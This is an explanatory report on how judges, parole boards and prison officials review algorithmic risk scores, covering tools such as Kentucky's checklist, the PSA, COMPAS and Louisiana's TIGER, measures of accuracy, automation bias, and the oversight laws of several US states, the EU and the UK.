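# Human Review of Algorithmic Risk Scores in Parole and Release Decisions

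## How a risk score is made and who reviews it

Courts, parole boards and prison services use statistical tools to estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date, break the conditions of release or commit a new offence. These tools use recorded facts about the person to compute a risk score, a number that estimates the chance of a stated outcome, such as rearrest within two years. The score rarely settles the matter by itself. A reviewer, such as a judge, parole board member or prison official, sees it and can decide otherwise.

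An override is a decision that departs from the tool's output. A harsh override is stricter than that output, and a lenient one is milder. Some reviewers almost never override the tool, while others do so in most cases. A review is nominal if the outcome does not depend on the reviewer's own judgment of the case, even though a person formally made the decision.

### Who decides

Bail decisions have been studied the most. Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home to await trial or stays in jail, often after only a few minutes' discussion. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, says the legal aim is to set the lightest bail that will still bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. Release often depends on money bail, a sum the defendant must post before leaving jail. McKay (2025), in *Who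 decides?*, describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Bail tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again in the short period before trial.

Parole comes after conviction, when a board decides whether a prisoner can serve the rest of a sentence in the community. In England and Wales, the Parole Board, an independent body sponsored by the Ministry of Justice, makes this decision. Since 31 December 2025, its most serious cases can be referred to the High Court. According to No5's *The Parole Board* (2025), a briefing from a barristers' chambers, a minister may direct the Board to refer a release if the prisoner is serving a sentence for murder, rape, terrorism or the death of a child. One condition is that the release would probably undermine public confidence in the parole system.

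Prison officials decide on temporary leave and moves to more open conditions. In Catalonia, they see the output of a tool named RisCanvi when making these decisions. Early release can also happen without an individual decision, when a legislature shortens the share of a sentence that everyone in some category must serve. Judges also consult risk scores at sentencing, and probation services use them to decide how closely to supervise someone.

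These differences limit how far findings from one setting apply to another. A bail judge who spends a few minutes on the phone may treat the same score quite differently from a parole panel that has a dossier and holds a hearing. A parole tool also has to predict years ahead, rather than the weeks or months a bail tool covers.

### From recorded facts to a band

Kentucky's scale is public and short, so its steps are easy to follow. The state has scored defendants since 1976. Its older 13-item form drew on tools from other places, and *Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument Validation* found a strong association between the form's risk levels and later failures. Albright reports that the state's pretrial agency fitted a regression to Kentucky's own records for the version used from March 2011 to mid-2013. The regression estimated how strongly each fact about a defendant was associated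 with a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, holding the other facts constant.

The agency produced a checklist of twelve questions. After booking, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, filled in the checklist, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The table shows the checklist applied to an invented defendant.

| What earns points on the 2011 form | Points | The invented defendant | His points |
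|---|---|---|---|
| No verified local address, or less than 12 months in the area | 2 | Moved there five months ago | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | Employer confirms his job | 0 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 | Class D felony | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanour | 2 | Missed one hearing | 2 |
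| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 | No | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanour convictions | 2 | Two | 2 |
| Prior felony convictions | 1 | None | 0 |
| Prior violent crime convictions | 1 | None | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | None | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 | None | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | | **13** |

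A risk band is a range of scores that share one label. Kentucky labelled totals of 0 to 5 low, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, so this man, with 13, is moderate by a single point. If his employer had not answered the phone, his means of support would have stayed unverified and he would have been high risk. Without the pending case, which adds seven points, he would score 6 and still be moderate. Officers told the judge only the band, so the judge could not have distinguished a score of 6 from a score of 13.

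The probability attached to a score is the share of earlier people with that score who failed. In an invented example, if 20 of every 100 released defendants with 13 points failed, a score of 13 means a 20% chance of failure. Kentucky's judges were not given these probabilities. As Albright points out, a judge who hears "moderate" learns that the case is riskier than a "low" one, but not how risky either is.

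Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) describes validation as a comparison between the scores people received and how often they later failed. Sometimes the comparison shows that two risk labels mean nearly the same thing. CRJ's *Riverside Pretrial Assistance to California* (2017) covers 568 defendants in Riverside whom officials had scored with a tool from Virginia. In the "low" band, 9.5% failed, compared with 12.2% in the "below average" band. This difference was not significant, so a reviewer who treated the two groups differently would have been responding to the labels rather than to a demonstrated difference in failure rates.

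### From a band to a recommendation

A recommendation is the action that a tool or its rules propose, such as release or detention. It is separate from the prediction. In June 2011, for example, a new Kentucky law added recommendations to the state's existing risk bands without changing the points or the bands. The law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Judges could still set money bail if they gave a reason.

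Kentucky's legislators chose the cutoff of 14 to reduce the burden of a growing jail population; nothing in the scores required it. About 90% of cases fell in the low and moderate bands, but before the law, judges had forgone money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that to keep that rate, the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

A judge who rejected the recommendation might therefore have accepted the prediction and disagreed only about how much risk to tolerate. Anyone who counts overrides needs to know whether the reviewer rejected the prediction or the recommendation.

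### The tools in use

Kentucky's checklist is typical of the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that most tools now in use rely on older actuarial statistics. Few use machine learning, in which a program fits many versions of a formula to past data and keeps the one with the smallest error. The only advanced example they could identify in real use was a decision aid at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. It is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the case.

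One plausible reason is that risk tools have little data for machine learning to use. Machine learning brings its largest gains with rich data such as images, sound or text, while a risk tool typically has a person's age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. Comparisons of the newer and older methods on crime data have given mixed results. Machine-learning models are also harder to explain to the people who must use them.

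The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a prominent bail tool. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment*, developers funded by the Arnold foundation (LJAF) searched 746,525 cases from more than 300 jurisdictions for the facts that best predicted failure, and Kentucky began piloting the resulting tool in 2013. The PSA adds up whole-number weights for nine factors. Officials can complete it without interviewing the defendant, a saving that LJAF emphasised in *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014).

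The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. Local rules then turn these into a recommendation, usually through a grid with one score along each side and a type of release in each cell. Each jurisdiction writes its own grid, so a defendant with the same scores can get different recommendations in two counties.

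*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes the tool's use in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the choice there as one between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail. That choice does not by itself determine who stays in jail. Some defendants pay the cash and leave, and some with signature bonds remain in jail at the request of immigration or other authorities.

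COMPAS, a commercial tool from Equivant (formerly Northpointe), is much less open, because the company keeps the weights as a trade secret. Judges have used it both before trial and at sentencing. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company's guide, which describes the scores as based largely on criminal history, with limited use of facts that can change, such as criminal associates and substance abuse.

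Researchers disagree about what kind of formula COMPAS uses. Albright calls it a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite outside attempts to reconstruct it, which indicate something close to a simple weighted sum. The weighted-sum view has better support because it comes from tests of the tool's actual outputs, but only the company could settle the question. Either way, a judge with a COMPAS score cannot find the one answer that moved a defendant into a higher band, whereas anyone can do so with the Kentucky form.

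### How accurate the scores are

The share of predictions that turn out right is a misleading measure when most people do not fail. In an invented example, a tool sorts 1,000 released defendants into high risk and not high risk, and 150 of them later fail.

| | Later failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 75 | 225 (false alarms) | 300 |
| Not rated high risk | 75 (misses) | 625 | 700 |
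| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The invented tool classifies 700 people correctly. A tool that rated nobody high risk would classify 850 correctly but would be useless. The invented tool is informative because 25% of the people it rates high risk fail, compared with about 11% of the rest, though most of the people it rates high risk do not fail.

KyPolicy's *Disparate Justice* reports that in Kentucky in 2018, 76% of the released defendants whom the state's tool rated at higher risk of reoffending faced no new charge before trial. KyPolicy presents this figure as a criticism, but it is consistent with a working tool. Among all released defendants, 89% faced no new charge, so those rated higher risk were about twice as likely as the average released defendant to face a new charge.

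A lower cut-off for "high risk" catches more of the people who will fail but also wrongly flags more people who will not. A higher cut-off has the opposite effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that choosing the cut-off is a value judgment because it depends on how bad each error is, which the data cannot establish.

Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means the tool puts every such pair in the right order. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues that found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Tools in that range order between 27 and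 36 of every 100 pairs wrongly. For sentencing tools, another review found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

A risk tool is calibrated if its percentages match actual reoffending rates, so that about 10% of the people it gives a 10% chance of reoffending do reoffend. A tool can have a good AUC and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a calibrated tool would make the percentages too low but leave the order of the cases, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Few validation studies report calibration, so a reviewer who sees "20%" on a form often has little basis for deciding whether to believe it.

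All these measures lack data on how detained people would have behaved if released, because reoffending can be observed only among people who were free to reoffend. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A score with an AUC of around 0.7 deserves some weight, but much less than complete trust. Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Much of the early research on this bias concerned aviation, as cockpits gained automatic monitors and alerts. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would not.

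Those pilots made an error of commission by following an output that was wrong. An error of omission is the failure to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. A parole board member makes an error of commission by refusing release over a "high" rating that is based on someone else's conviction, entered in the wrong file. A member makes an error of omission by overlooking a recent threat to a former partner because the rating is "low" and the tool has no field for threats.

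Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people give an automated output less weight than its accuracy warrants. People tend to forgive a human adviser's mistakes more easily than a program's, even when the program makes fewer.

Both definitions refer to accuracy, not agreement with the tool. A board that agrees with the tool in 95% of cases may be deferring to it, or may have read the files and reached the same conclusions. A judge who overrides it half the time may be averse to algorithms, or may have information the tool lacks.

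### Why a person still decides

That last possibility, private information, is the usual reason for keeping a reviewer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express it in two formulas. The tool's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded facts. The reviewer's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is what the reviewer can observe and the tool cannot, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a striking but irrelevant detail. f and g also differ because a formula treats the same facts the same way every time and a person may not. So a reviewer predicts better than the tool only if U improves the prediction by more than the noise and inconsistency worsen it.

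U and ε are hard to separate in practice. The two authors put expressions of remorse under U and demeanour under ε, but a parole panel observes both at once in the person's face and voice.

Release decisions also depend on more than predicted risk. A sentencing judge may weigh deterrence or retribution, which no reoffending score measures, and the English test for sending a parole case to the High Court refers to public confidence. This is less true of bail in the United States, where the law largely limits the judge to considering the risks that the tool predicts.

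Accountability also matters, because someone has to answer for the decision and correct mistakes in the record. A formula counts false entries the same way as true ones, so a reviewer can help only by checking the records behind the score. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports complaints from prisoners in England and Wales that they could not challenge falsehoods held about them. But accountability also gives reviewers a reason to be harsh because, as McKay observes, a mistaken release can become visible and a needless detention cannot.

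### Tools entering release decisions in 2026

The UK government's published descriptions of its AI projects do not support the idea that software has started choosing which British prisoners to free, although a reader could easily conclude this from The National's headline, *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (14 October 2026).

Under the early release scheme in England and Wales, a statute sets the release point according to the sentence and the category of prisoner, without a risk score. The Institute for Government's *How will the new prison early release scheme work?* attributes the changes to the Sentencing Act 2026. Neilson's *Early release and the progression model* reports that ministers then delayed the start by a month and narrowed eligibility. Since 1 October, eligible prisoners have been leaving after a third of their sentence instead of 40% or 50%. Xinhua's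 *Early release of prisoners begins in England, Wales under new scheme* (2026) reports estimates of about 700 releases on the first day and about 4,500 by June 2027.

The AI handles paperwork around releases. The UK government's *Prisons and probation* lists software that extracts key details from court warrant emails so that they reach the right prison promptly, and software that links data within a prisoner's digital profile. Both are meant to prevent releases in error. A separate digital service calculates release dates, and staff have been updating it for the new Act. The UK government's *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors* also presents AI as a way to help frontline staff avoid mistakes.

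The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a set of case studies from autumn 2026, covers transcription of probation meetings, online check-ins and a chatbot for people on probation. It also includes one risk score, which estimates how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year. Every prison has been able to use the score since 2019. The ministry describes it as a way to manage violence in custody. None of the case studies describes a tool that selects people for release.

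In England and Wales, the risk scores used in individual release decisions come from an older tool, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), whose reoffending estimates go into parole dossiers. Statewatch obtained figures showing 9,420 assessments in one week and reported that the government planned to replace OASys with a new digital tool in 2026. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) include risk assessment and the early identification of reoffending among the uses of AI already proposed for probation. Clinks' *Probation reforms* describes the system ministers have chosen for supervision after release, in which an actuarial model produces a proposed level of supervision for each person and a practitioner adds their own assessment of serious harm.

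## What the law requires of the human reviewer

In Louisiana, a risk score can end a parole case before any reviewer hears it. Virginia requires only that a person be involved in the decision. Wisconsin judges must receive written warnings with the score and give reasons for the sentence besides the score. European law goes further by specifying what reviewers must be able to understand and do.

### Louisiana: no hearing without a low score

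A Louisiana law that took effect on 1 August 2024 allows parole only for prisoners whom a risk tool has rated low risk, so a prisoner with a moderate score cannot get parole even if they meet every other condition. The Louisiana Legislature's summary, *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), lists those other conditions, which include three years without a major disciplinary offence and 100 hours of pre-release classes where the prison offers them.

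The tool is TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. ProPublica reported in April 2025 that the state corrections department and Louisiana State University researchers had developed it about ten years earlier to identify which prisoners needed classes or counselling. Most of its inputs are facts a prisoner cannot change, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. It does not factor in anything the prisoner has done in prison to reform.

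Officials began using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018, and until 2024 the board could disregard the score. Some members refused parole to anyone scored above low risk, while others gave more weight to conduct in prison. In 2021 the board heard the case of Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years for drug and gun offences and had a moderate score. His warden praised his work on his addictions, and a board member asked whether the tool might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not broken his parole conditions.

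Calvin Alexander had the same score and a similar record. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, with a hearing scheduled for September 2024. Two months before the hearing, officials wrote that he was no longer eligible. Nobody can know whether the board would have released him, but the new law prevented it from considering whether his score was wrong.

The rule lets board members override a low risk score to refuse release, but not a moderate or high score to grant it. Louisiana's *RS 15:574.2*, which contains the rule, still requires the board to consider each prisoner's conduct, employment and attitude in prison. That information can no longer lead to release for anyone with a moderate or high score.

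At the time of ProPublica's report, about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, though some of them could not have applied for parole anyway. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores.

Parole fell by much more than those cancellations would explain, and the score rule accounts for only part of the fall. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) reports 185 releases in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, against 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. At the earlier release rate, that many hearings would have produced about 343 releases, so the board was also refusing a larger share of the people it heard. Its director pointed to 2017 reforms that had widened eligibility. Once the board had worked through the newly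 eligible prisoners, fewer candidates remained, and more of them had convictions for violent or sexual offences. The score rule also took effect about seven months into Landry's two years.

The statute, including its 2025 amendments, still contains the rule. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) still reported in May that the governor had largely ceded the board's power to an algorithm. The statute does not name TIGER, so the corrections secretary could approve a different validated tool without new legislation. The rule will affect fewer people over time because the state has also abolished parole for nearly everyone imprisoned for later crimes.

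Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses scores to exclude people from parole automatically. Several legal scholars thought the rule might breach the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment retroactively. Prisoners were sentenced when parole was open to them, and good behaviour cannot now lower their scores.

### Virginia: a person must be involved

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) applies to decisions from bail and sentencing to parole and supervision. It covers any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and produces recommendations or predictions, which is broad enough to include most risk tools. The official responsible for a decision must make it, and no decision may be made without "the involvement of a human decision-maker", though the statute does not define "involvement".

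The original bill, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), was more specific. It would have required a qualified person to review the tool's output before anyone used it. The record would have had to include that output and the reason for accepting, changing or rejecting it. Legislators dropped these duties from the version they first passed, Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), which instead banned decisions made "solely on the basis" of a tool's recommendation or prediction.

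Governor Glenn Youngkin then returned the bill with the wording about involvement. Legislators accepted the change unanimously, according to the JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), from the court reporters' association that had lobbied for human oversight. The law took effect on 1 July 2025.

The table applies the wording of each version to three invented ways of refusing parole.

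| What happens | Original bill | Version legislators first passed | Final statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses parole and no official looks at the case | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| An official signs a list of 50 refusals without opening a file or recording a reason | Unlawful | Unlawful, but hard to prove | Probably lawful |
| An official reads only the score and writes "I agree with it" in each file | Probably lawful | Unlawful, but hard to prove | Probably lawful |

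The original bill banned sole reliance on a tool only where there was no documented oversight, so a stock phrase might have satisfied it. The documentation requirement would at least have left a record that prisoners could challenge and researchers could count. The version that legislators first passed had a better test of substance but did not require officials to keep evidence of how they decided. The final statute includes neither the documentation requirement nor the test of substance.

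The Virginia law lets people challenge the use of a tool's recommendation or prediction wherever existing law already allows it. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) told legislators that the governor's changes would remove the provision on challenges, but the final text keeps one. A prisoner will find it hard to bring a challenge if no record shows what the tool produced or how the official used it.

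### Wisconsin: warnings and independent reasons

*State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, concerned sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. His presentence report included high COMPAS scores. The judge mentioned them when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

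Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a tool whose weights were secret, and that the use of group statistics denied him an individualized sentence. He also objected to the tool's use of gender. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers about his record and dispute the resulting scores, and that the judge remained free to disagree with the scores (full opinion on FindLaw).

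The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They also may not treat it as the determining factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision. They must explain other factors that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply consistently, because the court also approved using scores to divert low-risk people from prison, which means using them to help decide who goes to prison.

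Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now include these warnings:

- The company has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring.
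- The developer intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

The *Harvard Law Review*'s 2017 comment on *State v. Loomis* argues that these warnings are unlikely to change how judges weigh risk scores. Judges learn that studies have "raised questions" but not how serious the problems are, so they cannot tell how much to discount a score. The comment also points to anchoring, the tendency for a number to pull later judgments towards it even when the evidence behind it is weak. However, *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) cites early evidence from simulated trials that warnings about low accuracy may help.

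The case shows a weakness in the requirement for independent reasons. At sentencing, the judge cited the risk tools as one reason for ruling out probation. At a later hearing, the same judge said the sentence would have been the same without them, and the Supreme Court relied on that statement. But a judge defending a sentence has a motive to say this, and someone influenced by a risk score may not know it.

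Two justices wanted a clearer standard. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, and that the court had refused a brief from the tool's developer.

*Loomis* applies only partly to parole. The warning that COMPAS was not meant for sentencing would not apply, and the constitutional argument is weaker. Defendants have a due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, but the US Supreme Court held in *Greenholtz* (1979) that the Constitution does not itself give prisoners a right to parole.

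### The European Union: from "solely automated" to automation bias

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, applies when public authorities prosecute crimes or carry out sentences, including when they decide on parole and prison leave. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them with safeguards that include at least a right to human intervention. A country could therefore let software refuse prison leave, as long as the prisoner could then ask for a person to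 intervene.

Both provisions depend on the word "solely". In their 2018 guidelines on the GDPR, Europe's data protection authorities advised that a decision is still solely automated if a person routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result. On that reading, an authority cannot avoid the provisions by having an official sign whatever the tool produces. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

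In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to the score itself. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that people would otherwise lack protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

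SCHUFA was about credit, but the Law Enforcement Directive uses similar language, so a prisoner could argue that a score which officials nearly always follow is itself the decision. The court did not specify what percentage of decisions must match the score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A high agreement rate would support the prisoner's argument but not prove it, because the officials might have reached the same conclusions from the file alone.

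The EU's AI Act adds duties for the people who build and use the tools. Many of the systems that authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk under the Act, which defines those authorities to include bodies that carry out criminal penalties. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Developers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the authority using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

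Article 14 requires developers to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of automation bias. An agency could meet that standard with a training slide, even if its reviewers still failed to resist the bias.

These duties do not apply to reoffending tools yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the start date for the group of high-risk uses that includes these tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the delayed uses. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26. The original 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

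The Act may not cover some tools, because its definition of an AI system excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A short checklist with fixed points might not qualify, although Virginia's broader definition would probably cover it if a computer adds up the score. This exclusion matters more for release decisions than for many other uses of AI, because most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods.

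### The United Kingdom: meaningful involvement

The UK kept its own versions of the two European provisions after leaving the EU, and rewrote them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

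The new test appears in both the UK GDPR and Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers law enforcement. Part 3 is the relevant law for release decisions because the authorities it covers include the Parole Board and the purposes it covers include carrying out criminal penalties.

The 2025 Act clarified the definition but relaxed the restriction. Authorities may now make significant decisions by automated means alone, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health or ethnicity are involved. They must generally tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

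A parole panel that reads a dossier and questions the prisoner would easily pass the test of meaningful involvement. The test matters more for quick, routine decisions. When an actuarial model proposes a level of supervision and a busy probation officer accepts it, the officer's part may be too small to be meaningful.

Zerilli and colleagues explain that under British public law, an official who is given discretion by statute must actually exercise it. The official may not follow a policy blindly, or pass the choice to an outsider unless the statute permits it. They conclude that uncritical reliance on an algorithm "probably amounts to a breach". This principle could apply to a reviewer who has full power to override a risk score but never considers doing so. However, this use of the principle has little history in court. Zerilli and colleagues also looked at policing, immigration, welfare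 and health care in six other countries, and found that legal questions about automation bias had not been a major concern in any of them.

### The conditions of a meaningful review

No single law contains a complete definition of a meaningful review, but five conditions recur.

The most basic requirement is authority to depart from the score in either direction. Louisiana's board can now depart from it in only one. Legal authority can also be hard to use, for example if reviewers have to justify disagreeing with the score but not agreeing with it. New York's parole board must give individual reasons when it refuses release despite a favourable score.

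Reviewers also need access to the case file and to the basis of the score. They need the file to add information that the score doesn't include, and they need to know what went into the score to avoid counting the same fact twice. The judge in Loomis cited the defendant's criminal history and then the COMPAS result as further support. According to the company's guide, the scores are based largely on criminal history, so the two reasons may have been mostly the same.

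Competence means knowing what the score predicts, over what period and how often it is wrong. The European guidelines and Article 26 both require competent reviewers. Seniority does not guarantee this knowledge. According to Justice Abrahamson's opinion, the highest court in Wisconsin could not get clear answers about how COMPAS worked, even after full briefing and argument.

None of these laws sets a minimum review time, though a reviewer who must consider all the relevant data needs long enough to read it. Kentucky's bail judges, who decided by phone within minutes, could hardly have read it all. A parole panel is much better placed to do this if its caseload leaves time to prepare.

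Finally, reviewers need their own reasons, which Loomis requires and Virginia's original bill would have put on record. Good reasons refer to facts about the person that would support the decision without the score. They show that the reviewer could justify the outcome, but a reviewer who had already decided to follow the tool could write the same reasons.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

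A reviewer can meet all these conditions and still fail to notice when the tool is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most of these policies assume abilities people do not have.

Green bases his argument on experiments and field studies in which people follow wrong outputs, override correct ones, and struggle to judge how reliable a tool is. Explanations and training have not reliably fixed this, so a rule that depends on reviewers catching errors gives little protection. Green thinks such a rule can also do harm, because an agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate or secret tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the decision goes wrong, that person takes the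 blame for a tool that someone else chose.

In Loomis, the court responded to doubts about the scores' secrecy, accuracy and racial bias largely by trusting judges to give the scores the right weight.

Green would require an agency, before adopting a tool, to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review both, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

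Some evidence counts against Green's pessimism about reviewers. Zerilli and colleagues found signs that people use algorithms more critically when they are accountable for the result. Designs that force users to stop and think can also reduce over-reliance, though users tend to dislike them. But the same review reports that automation bias affects experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. This evidence supports testing particular designs, but it doesn't justify assuming that any reviewer will be adequate.

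Another reply is that reviewers do more than check predictions. Allen's board considered how he had changed in prison, which TIGER did not measure. This is a good reason to keep a reviewer, but much of Green's argument still holds, because a hearing that is valuable to the prisoner can still be a poor way to detect a badly calibrated tool.

Another danger is that officials will use the weaknesses of human review as a reason to abolish it. Zerilli and colleagues recommend barring people from interfering with a system that performs substantially better than they do. That condition would be hard to meet for release decisions, given the tools' modest accuracy and the selective labels problem. Louisiana removed the board's discretion without showing that TIGER made better decisions. The bill's author said it would make the system more efficient, and supporters cited a backlog, but ProPublica found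 that the number of cases heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

Individual and institutional oversight can also work together. The AI Act combines Article 14 with duties on accuracy and risk management, and the Loomis court said that jurisdictions using these tools must be able to monitor them. Green's criticism that oversight legitimises flawed tools is therefore strongest against laws like Virginia's, which require a person to be involved but don't require evidence that the tool is accurate or that the person can correct its errors.

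## Showing the score: numbers, colours and confidence

A reviewer with full authority to reject a score may still misread it. Two forms can present the same estimate accurately and leave very different impressions of the risk, so the people who design the form influence the decision.

Suppose a tool estimates that a prisoner applying for parole has a 35% chance of reoffending within two years, with an uncertainty range of 25% to 45%. Its designers have chosen to show any estimate of 30% or higher in red. Every display in this table is consistent with those facts.

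| What the form shows | What a reviewer may conclude | Decision it invites |
|---|---|---|
| 35% chance of reoffending | He will probably stay out of trouble, but the risk is real | Release with strict conditions |
| 35 of every 100 people like him reoffend | Releasing people like him means 35 new offenders | Refusal |
| 65% chance of not reoffending | The odds are in his favour | Release |
| "High risk", in red | He is dangerous | Refusal |
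| 35%, with a range of 25% to 45% | He may or may not belong in the red band | A closer look at the file |
| "High risk, 85% confidence" | He has an 85% chance of reoffending | Refusal |
| "Recommended action: refuse" | The rules call for refusal | Refusal, unless the file gives a strong reason for release |

These first reactions are plausible, but experiments support some better than others. Most of those experiments concern sentencing, bail or involuntary psychiatric commitment rather than parole.

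### What "confidence" can mean

The 35% is the estimated chance of reoffending. If the tool is calibrated, about 35 of every 100 people with this score reoffend.

The range of 25% to 45% describes the uncertainty of the 35% estimate. Suppose the designers had records of 100 earlier prisoners with this score, 35 of whom reoffended. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 45%. With 1,000 records and the same reoffending rate, it would run from about 32% to 38%. The extra records would make the estimate more precise, but this prisoner's estimated chance of reoffending would still be 35%.

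A form can also report confidence in the classification, meaning the probability that the man belongs in the red band. The probability that the true rate for people with his score is above 30% is roughly 85% with 100 records and more than 99% with 1,000. The form could then show "high risk, 99% confidence" for someone who will probably not reoffend. A reviewer who mistook the 99% for his chance of reoffending would overstate the danger almost threefold.

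This kind of certainty also depends on the categories the program uses. A program that sorts people only into "will reoffend" and "will not reoffend" would normally choose "will not reoffend" for this man and report 65% confidence. The word "confidence" on a form is therefore useless unless the designers state what the figure measures.

Some tools already report the risk estimate and its confidence interval separately. *The Classification of Violence Risk* (2006) describes software that estimates how likely psychiatric patients are to be violent. The software's report gives this likelihood, which can range from 1% to 76%, along with its confidence interval and the risk factors it is based on. A parole board member with a report like this could see how uncertain the estimate was and check the risk factors against the file.

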